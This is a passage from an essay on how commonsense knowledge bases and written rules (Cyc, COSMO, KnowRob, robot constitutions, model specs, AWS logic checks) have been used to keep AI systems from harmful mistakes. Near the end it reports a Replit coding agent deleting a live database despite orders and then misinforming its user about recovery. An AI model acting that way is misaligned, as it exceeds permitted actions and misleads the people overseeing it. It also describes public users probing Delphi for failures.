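Some of that gap may come from task length, since independent mistakes at only 2.4% of steps would spoil about 22% of ten-step tasks. The rest may be the difference between knowing about a hazard and acting on it, which SafetyALFRED measures. A model that already recognises most hazards would probably benefit less from another thousand facts about them than from a check at every step, which is the part of VIRF that depends least on the size of its knowledge base.

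Google DeepMind has tried a simpler kind of written guidance called a robot constitution, a list of behavioural rules in plain language given to the model that plans a robot's actions. The company used one in AutoRT, a trial with real robots in office buildings. Later, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues had models write the rules and built a benchmark, ASIMOV, from real scenes and hospital injury reports. The hospital reports are useful because they record accidents that people did not foresee and would not think to put in a manual.

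The method also revises the rules to add nuance, much like adding exceptions to a default rule, but in plain language. The best generated constitution matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time, outperforming both human-written constitutions and no constitution.

That last result is the opposite of VIRF's, where the machine-drafted rules added almost nothing and the hand-written ones provided most of the benefit. The source material for the rules may matter more than who wrote them. VIRF's drafts came from official advice about hazards that its simulator mostly couldn't reproduce, while the people who wrote its other rules knew what the simulator contained. DeepMind's models drew their rules from real-world material similar to what the benchmark tests. Even so, 84.3% agreement means the model disagrees with people on nearly one judgement in six, and agreeing with people about a described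 situation is easier than acting safely in a real one.

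## Deployed systems and public trials

Outside the laboratory, commonsense knowledge bases have mostly helped people find things, such as patient records, photographs and shoes. A person then decides what to do with the result, so these systems can rarely make a mistake as harmful as microwaving a metal pot. A few robots and chatbots have gone further, acting on written norms or giving advice based on them.

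### Cyc at the Cleveland Clinic

Cyc's best-documented use was searching heart patients' records at the Cleveland Clinic. In one example from *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010), doctors wanted to know whether surgeons had ever fitted a certain type of aortic valve in reverse to replace a mitral valve, and how often infections followed. Researchers used to explain such questions to a medically trained go-between, who passed them to a database specialist. Email logs for 900 of these queries show that an answer took about a month on average.

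The Cyc-based system let the researcher ask directly:

1. The researcher types the question in English, and the software picks out the medical terms.
2. Cyc offers short statements with blanks in them, such as one saying that a certain valve model was implanted. The researcher selects the ones that match the question.
3. Cyc combines these fragments into one formal query, which means working out which blanks refer to the same thing.
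4. The researcher checks an English paraphrase of the query and can correct it.
5. Cyc translates the query into database searches and combines the results into a table.

Cyc uses common sense to avoid mistakes when it combines the fragments. It rules out combinations in which the patient and the surgeon are the same person, or in which a valve is an operation, because a valve is an object and an operation is an event. Cyc had contained the distinction between objects and events since 1985. It also handles differences in wording. One database recorded a valve only by its model number, and Cyc supplied the fact that this model is a pericardial aortic valve. Researchers could open an explanation of each answer to see the facts behind it.

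Most new queries took between one and ten weeks before the system existed, and between 5 and 50 minutes in 2010. The hospital had previously handled about 300 new queries a year in these specialities. The new system processed more than 2,000 queries a week, but this total isn't comparable because it includes fixed sets of queries that the hospital regularly reran, such as one of 275 for a surgeons' society.

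The saving in time is large enough to be convincing, even though the system's builders reported it. It is harder to determine how much Cyc's common sense contributed, because the new process also removed two go-betweens and added a purpose-built interface and medical knowledge written for the project. By Lenat and colleagues' count, each query drew on hundreds of assertions that predated the project. They had enlarged the knowledge base by only about 2%.

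That count is some evidence against the claim by former employees, quoted by Liu, that Cycorp's projects relied heavily on custom algorithms. But it doesn't show that the results would have been worse without those assertions. Raman and colleagues' experiments with corrupted graphs show that a system can process a fact without depending on it. Removing the general knowledge and rerunning the queries would have been a better test.

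Extending the system also took considerable work. Adding cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart, required about 500 new concepts and 6,500 new assertions. Half of these concerned the words doctors use. Others specified what doctors meant by vague terms such as "left atrial enlargement", which meant a diameter above 3.8 cm in women and 4.2 cm in men.

Cyc only supplied information here. If it misread a question, the researcher could usually see the error in the paraphrase or the first few answers, stop the search and try again. Lenat and colleagues hoped that doctors would later use the system to choose treatments for individual patients, where an unnoticed misreading could harm the patient.

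### Cyc's other customers

Cyc's other known applications range from web search to school mathematics. They differ in who, or what, acted on its conclusions.

| Application | What Cyc did | Who or what acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lycos, a search engine, until 2001 | Worked out which meaning of a search term a user intended | The search engine |
| CycSecure, 2002 | Looked for weaknesses in a computer network | Security staff, including a US Strategic Command team that tried it |
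| Terrorism Knowledge Base, 2004–2008 | Stored facts about terrorism and answered questions about them | Intelligence analysts |
| MathCraft | Ran a simulated pupil for children to teach | The simulated pupil |
| Lucid, a company launched in 2016 | Looked for investment insights and signs of insider trading | Banks and financial firms |

CycSecure came closest to preventing harm. It combined public reports of software faults with information from the machines on a network to predict how an attacker might exploit those faults. Explicit knowledge suits this task because a security team can check each step of a predicted attack. Measuring the system's benefit would require counting break-ins on similar networks with and without it.

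MathCraft is the only case in the table where Cyc directly controlled a character's behaviour. The character was a simulated pupil designed to make mistakes. It was always slightly more confused than the child teaching it, and made fewer mistakes as the child gave it good advice. Simulating such a pupil takes some understanding of how people go wrong, but the wrong kind of error in a fraction would not harm anyone.

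Lucid's best example is a possible case of insider dealing. According to MIT Technology Review, the system learned from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and inferred that they knew each other. An ordinary database search would have found that connection only if someone had thought to look for it. But the inference is a default rule, and people who sit next to each other don't always get to know each other. It gives an investigator reason to look further, but would be a poor basis for freezing someone's account automatically.

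### Agents that could afford to be wrong

A group at the MIT Media Lab accepted that its commonsense data was patchy and looked for applications where the gaps wouldn't matter much. *Beating Common Sense into Interactive Applications* (Lieberman, Liu and colleagues, 2004) surveys more than a dozen prototypes, most built on Open Mind Common Sense and early versions of ConceptNet.

"Beating Common Sense into Interactive Applications" lists some everyday mistakes that common sense might prevent. A phone should switch to vibrate at the symphony, and a calendar should warn its owner about a meeting at 2 a.m. or a plan to take a vegetarian to a steak house. Many of the prototypes the paper describes have less demanding tasks. One of them, Globuddy, was a phrasebook for tourists in unusual trouble. A user who typed "I've just been arrested" received translated sentences about lawyers and bail.

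Several of the prototypes had some test results, including these three:

| Prototype | What the knowledge base supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aria, which suggests photos as someone writes | Links between ideas, so that a story about a wedding brings up a photo labelled "bride" | The basic interface did well against the software sold with Kodak cameras |
| Empathy Buddy, which shows a face reacting to an email | The feelings that go with events, such as crashing a new car | Users found it more interactive and intelligent than faces chosen at random |
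| Text entry on a phone | Words that make sense together, so that "train st" becomes "train station" | About as good as guessing by word frequency, or slightly better |

The text-entry test is the most informative of the three because it compared common sense with a reasonable alternative, and the difference was small. The Kodak test evaluated Aria's basic interface, so people may have liked it for reasons unrelated to common sense. The remaining test used random faces as a baseline, which is easy to beat. Lieberman and colleagues describe all of these systems as early prototypes and say that none had a large commercial launch.

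Their design principle has lasted better than the programs. They wanted applications to be "fail-soft", so that a wrong inference would leave users no worse off than having no help. A program that answers questions has one chance to be right and disappoints people whenever it is wrong, but an agent that makes suggestions while someone writes an email can offer none when it has nothing useful to add, and the writer can ignore a bad one. Aria gave the user's own photo labels more weight than the agent's.

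When a robot boils a kettle, it is taking an action, not making a suggestion that its owner can ignore. But the same principle would work for warnings. If a robot used a patchy knowledge base only to raise objections to its plans, a gap would leave it no more dangerous than before, and a false alarm would only briefly distract its owner. Too many false alarms would still be a problem because owners might turn the warnings off, as people do with smoke detectors that go off when they make toast.

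One prototype helped disc jockeys choose music by using commonsense assumptions about what particular groups of people like. Such assumptions easily turn into stereotypes, because disc jockeys often judge a crowd by its age, ethnicity and dress. A camera measured how much people were dancing after each song. This gave the system evidence against bad assumptions, which a list of triples doesn't provide.

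### COSMO at Amazon

Amazon's COSMO reached far more people than any of these prototypes and has the best field test. *COSMO* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a knowledge base about why people buy things. Someone who searches for shoes for pregnant women may buy a slip-resistant pair. The shop's records contain the search and the purchase, but not the reason connecting them, that pregnant women need shoes that don't slip.

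Amazon's researchers built the base in five stages:

1. They sampled about 3.1 million pairs of products that customers had bought together, and 1.9 million pairs of a search and the purchase that followed. These covered 18 categories, from clothing to pet supplies.
2. Open language models, which the company could run without sending out private data, wrote possible reasons for each pair.
3. Automatic filters removed incomplete sentences, empty reasons such as "used for the same reason", and reasons that merely reworded the search or the product's name.
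4. People judged 30,000 of the remaining candidates. They answered five questions about each one, including whether it was plausible and whether it was typical of why people shop this way. Two people answered each question, and a third settled disagreements.
5. Classifiers trained on those answers scored all the other candidates, and the researchers kept those with a plausibility score above 0.5.

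The finished knowledge base has 6.3 million nodes and 29 million edges. The team also used the 30,000 judgements to train smaller language models, which can write reasons for new searches with less computation.

Human judges rejected most of the candidates. For searches, they found 44.3% of the reasons plausible and 35.0% typical. For products bought together, the figures were 14.5% and 9.0%, because the language models' reasons tended to cover only one of the two products. The researchers took this sample before the final filtering and weighted it towards less popular products, so the percentages don't measure the accuracy of the finished base. But they show that its quality depends heavily on the filter, as West and colleagues found with ATOMIC-10x.

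Amazon used part of this work to suggest ways of narrowing a search. A customer who types "camping" might see air mattresses as an option, followed by mattresses for lakeside or mountain camping. The company tested the feature on about 10% of its US traffic over several months. Yu and colleagues report that sales in that group rose by 0.7% and that customers used the navigation options 8% more. Given Amazon's size, they estimate that the sales gain is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

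The company reported these figures itself, without margins of error. The design is still much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because both groups of customers were shopping at the same time. However, the trial tested the whole feature, so some of the gain may come from giving people more buttons to press, regardless of the knowledge used to create them.

In the team's tests on recorded searches, adding COSMO's reasons improved results much more on a public dataset than on Amazon's private data. The task was to decide whether a product was an exact match for a search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Results were scored by macro F1, which gives each of the four answers equal weight and has a maximum of 100. Adding the reasons raised the score from 57.5 to 73.5 on the public dataset. On the private data, the score rose from 56.9 to 60.1 in the United States and by between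 1.0 and 1.8 points in Canada, Britain and India.

COSMO makes suggestions and leaves the decision to the customer. It also selects for typical statements, which is the wrong criterion for safety. A typical reason for buying bleach and ammonia together is that the bathroom is dirty. Knowing this would help a shop sell more cleaning products, but a safety system would need the much less typical fact that nobody should mix the two.

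### Robots that look things up

KnowRob, which Moritz Tenorth and Michael Beetz introduced at the Technical University of Munich in 2009, brought commonsense knowledge to real robots. Its main categories came from OpenCyc, and its developers added household facts that volunteers had written for a project related to Open Mind Common Sense. A robot's control program could query it for information such as where in a kitchen to look for a cup.

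KnowRob's most useful idea is to ground its answers in the positions that the robot's cameras have recorded. When the control program queries whether the cup is on the table, KnowRob can calculate the answer from those positions, so it doesn't need a stored statement. This keeps the description of the room up to date while the general facts stay fixed. It also addresses the problem of the spoon that moves with the teacup, provided that the cameras recorded the spoon.

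Other projects put such knowledge online for robots to share. RoboEarth, a European project that ran from 2010 to 2014, stored maps, models of objects and "action recipes", which list the steps of a task. In its final demonstration, robots used this information to help a patient in a mock hospital room in Eindhoven. RoboBrain, which began at Cornell University in 2014, collected knowledge from the web and from robots' own experience. A later service from Beetz's group, openEASE, lets researchers inspect records of what robots did and why.

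In these systems the knowledge base directly influenced movements. For example, a robot might open a particular cupboard because of a stored fact. But demonstrations in prepared rooms mainly show that the parts work together. They involve too few hours and too few surprises to show how often the robots would make a harmful mistake in someone's home.

### AutoRT's constitution in office buildings

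The trial of AutoRT, which Google DeepMind described in January 2024, was much larger. Over seven months, the company ran 52 robots, up to 20 at a time, in several office buildings to collect training data for future robots. The robots made about 77,000 attempts at 6,650 different tasks, such as picking up a snack or wiping a counter.

Each robot had wheels, a camera and one arm. A vision model described what was in front of the robot, and a language model proposed tasks. The language model then checked the proposals against a written constitution and sorted them into tasks for the robot alone, tasks that needed human help, and tasks to reject. Some of the rules were broad, beginning with a version of Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being. Under other, more practical rules, the robots were to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment,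 and anything that required two arms.

These rules are short but cover many situations. A ban on anything involving animals would stop a robot from putting a cat in a microwave, even if nobody had anticipated that case. But the same rules would make a household robot less useful, because it couldn't feed the cat or chop an onion. A company collecting data can choose other tasks, but the owner of a kitchen robot would want exceptions, and writing them would bring back the qualification problem.

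DeepMind's researchers set up scenes containing things the robots should leave alone, such as sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. They found that the language model suggested more acceptable tasks when its prompt included the constitution. Like the results from the simulated kitchens, this supports the claim that written rules change what a planner proposes. The test didn't measure whether the constitution prevented accidents.

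The office trial can't provide that measurement either, because the constitution was only one of several protections. Each robot stopped automatically if the force on its joints became too high. A human supervisor had to keep every working robot in sight and carried a switch to turn it off. DeepMind warned that prompting a model with rules can't guarantee safety.

Even if none of the 77,000 attempts injured anyone, the true injury rate could be as high as about 1 in 26,000 attempts (the usual 95% upper limit, three divided by the number of attempts). An unsupervised household robot that performed 50 tasks a day would reach 26,000 attempts in less than a year and a half.

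### Delphi meets the public

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi, the model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements, on a public website where anyone could type in an action and get a verdict. People quickly began looking for questions it would get wrong.

Visitors to the Delphi site found many objectionable answers. Delphi rated committing genocide as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". When visitors used the site to compare two situations, it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Screenshots spread widely, often without mention that the site was a research demonstration.

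The genocide answer is the same kind of mistake as Delphi's approval of mixing bleach and ammonia for an experiment. Delphi was highly accurate in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but those tests had revealed little of this problem because crowdworkers describing ordinary life rarely write questions about genocide that makes people happy.

The researchers removed the comparison feature, added warnings about the system's limits and strengthened its guards against racist and sexist statements. They couldn't simply delete the faulty rule, because Delphi has no list of rules to edit. In that respect, the episode supports Lenat and Marcus's case for knowledge that people can inspect and repair.

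Delphi's public trial was biased as a field test because visitors were trying to embarrass the system and shared its worst answers. It shows which failures were possible, but not how common they were. Delphi also only gave opinions. If a robot had acted on them, the same visitors would have been looking for ways to make it hurt somebody.

### How today's assistants receive their norms

Developers of current assistants still write norms down, but in documents that look more like a staff handbook than a knowledge base. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the company's rules above instructions from a business using the model, and ranks those above the user's instructions. Many of its rules are defaults that a business or user can change. They work like default rules in logic, except that the model has to interpret them.

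Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, relies more on explanation. It describes the values Anthropic hopes its model Claude will have and the reasons for them. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but the constitution includes a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments.

Both companies use these documents in training, so the norms become implicit knowledge in the model's weights. Neither company is known to have its assistant consult a base such as Cyc or ConceptNet for everyday facts. The documents cover matters such as how to weigh a user's wishes against harm to other people. The model is left to learn from ordinary text that, for example, metal sparks in a microwave.

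This division of labour makes sense given the experiments with planners, in which recent models recognised most hazards without a knowledge base. It also means an engineer who finds a mistake can edit the document in a minute, but must then retrain the model and check that its behaviour has changed.

### Business rules in formal logic

Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services product that became generally available in 2025, are closer to Cyc. They compare a language model's answer with a set of rules in formal logic. A business uploads a document, such as its policy on parental leave, and software drafts the rules from it for staff to review. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, a language model translates the exchange into logic, and a reasoning program tests whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on something nobody has specified.

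This resembles the hybrid that Lenat and Marcus proposed, in which a logical system checks a language model's output. However, the rules cover one company's policies and contain no common sense. A leave policy suits logic because somebody has already set its limits, such as a year of employment, whereas nobody has drawn up a complete list of what can safely go in a microwave.

Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99%, which is a best case. The figure measures how well the system verifies answers against the rules it has. If the uploaded policy is wrong or out of date, even a perfect check will approve answers that match its errors.

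### Three everyday failures

The five conditions a stored fact must meet to prevent a mistake help explain some public failures, though outsiders can only partly reconstruct what happened inside each system.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. His instruction was explicit and clearly covered the situation. The agent may have lost track of it during a long session, which would be a failure of retrieval. But the clearest failure was of obedience, since nothing outside the model stopped it from carrying out a forbidden command.

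A commonsense knowledge base would have added little. It might have supplied the fact that people don't like losing their data, but Lemkin had already made that clear. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from the live ones. This limits what an agent can do, whether or not it follows its instructions.

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered an online meal planner that used a language model to suggest recipes for whatever ingredients people had at home. When some users entered bleach and ammonia, the planner recommended mixing them as a refreshing drink. This danger is widely documented, so the model had probably learned about it but didn't apply that knowledge. Checking the ingredients against a short written list of substances that nobody should eat would have caught the problem before the model generated a recipe. Because people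 were deliberately entering unsuitable ingredients, the case doesn't show how often ordinary shoppers were at risk.

In May 2024, one of Google's search summaries suggested adding non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice matched an old joke on Reddit, and the system seems to have retrieved a statement that was relevant to the question but completely wrong. Adding more statements would help only if the system could also distinguish true statements from false ones. ConceptNet also contains jokes, including one that lists an ex-husband's back as a place to find a knife.

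Cases like these can suggest which safeguard was missing, but they can't show how many mistakes a knowledge base would prevent. To measure that, a company could copy the design of Amazon's shopping test, giving the knowledge base to a random share of its assistants and comparing their harmful mistakes with those of the rest. The Cleveland Clinic figures measure time and COSMO's measure revenue, so neither shows how many mistakes were prevented.

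If one session in 10,000 ends in a harmful mistake and the knowledge base would halve that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A popular chatbot could collect those quickly. AutoRT's whole fleet of robots made 77,000 attempts in seven months, so a comparable trial with robots would take a similar fleet about seven years.
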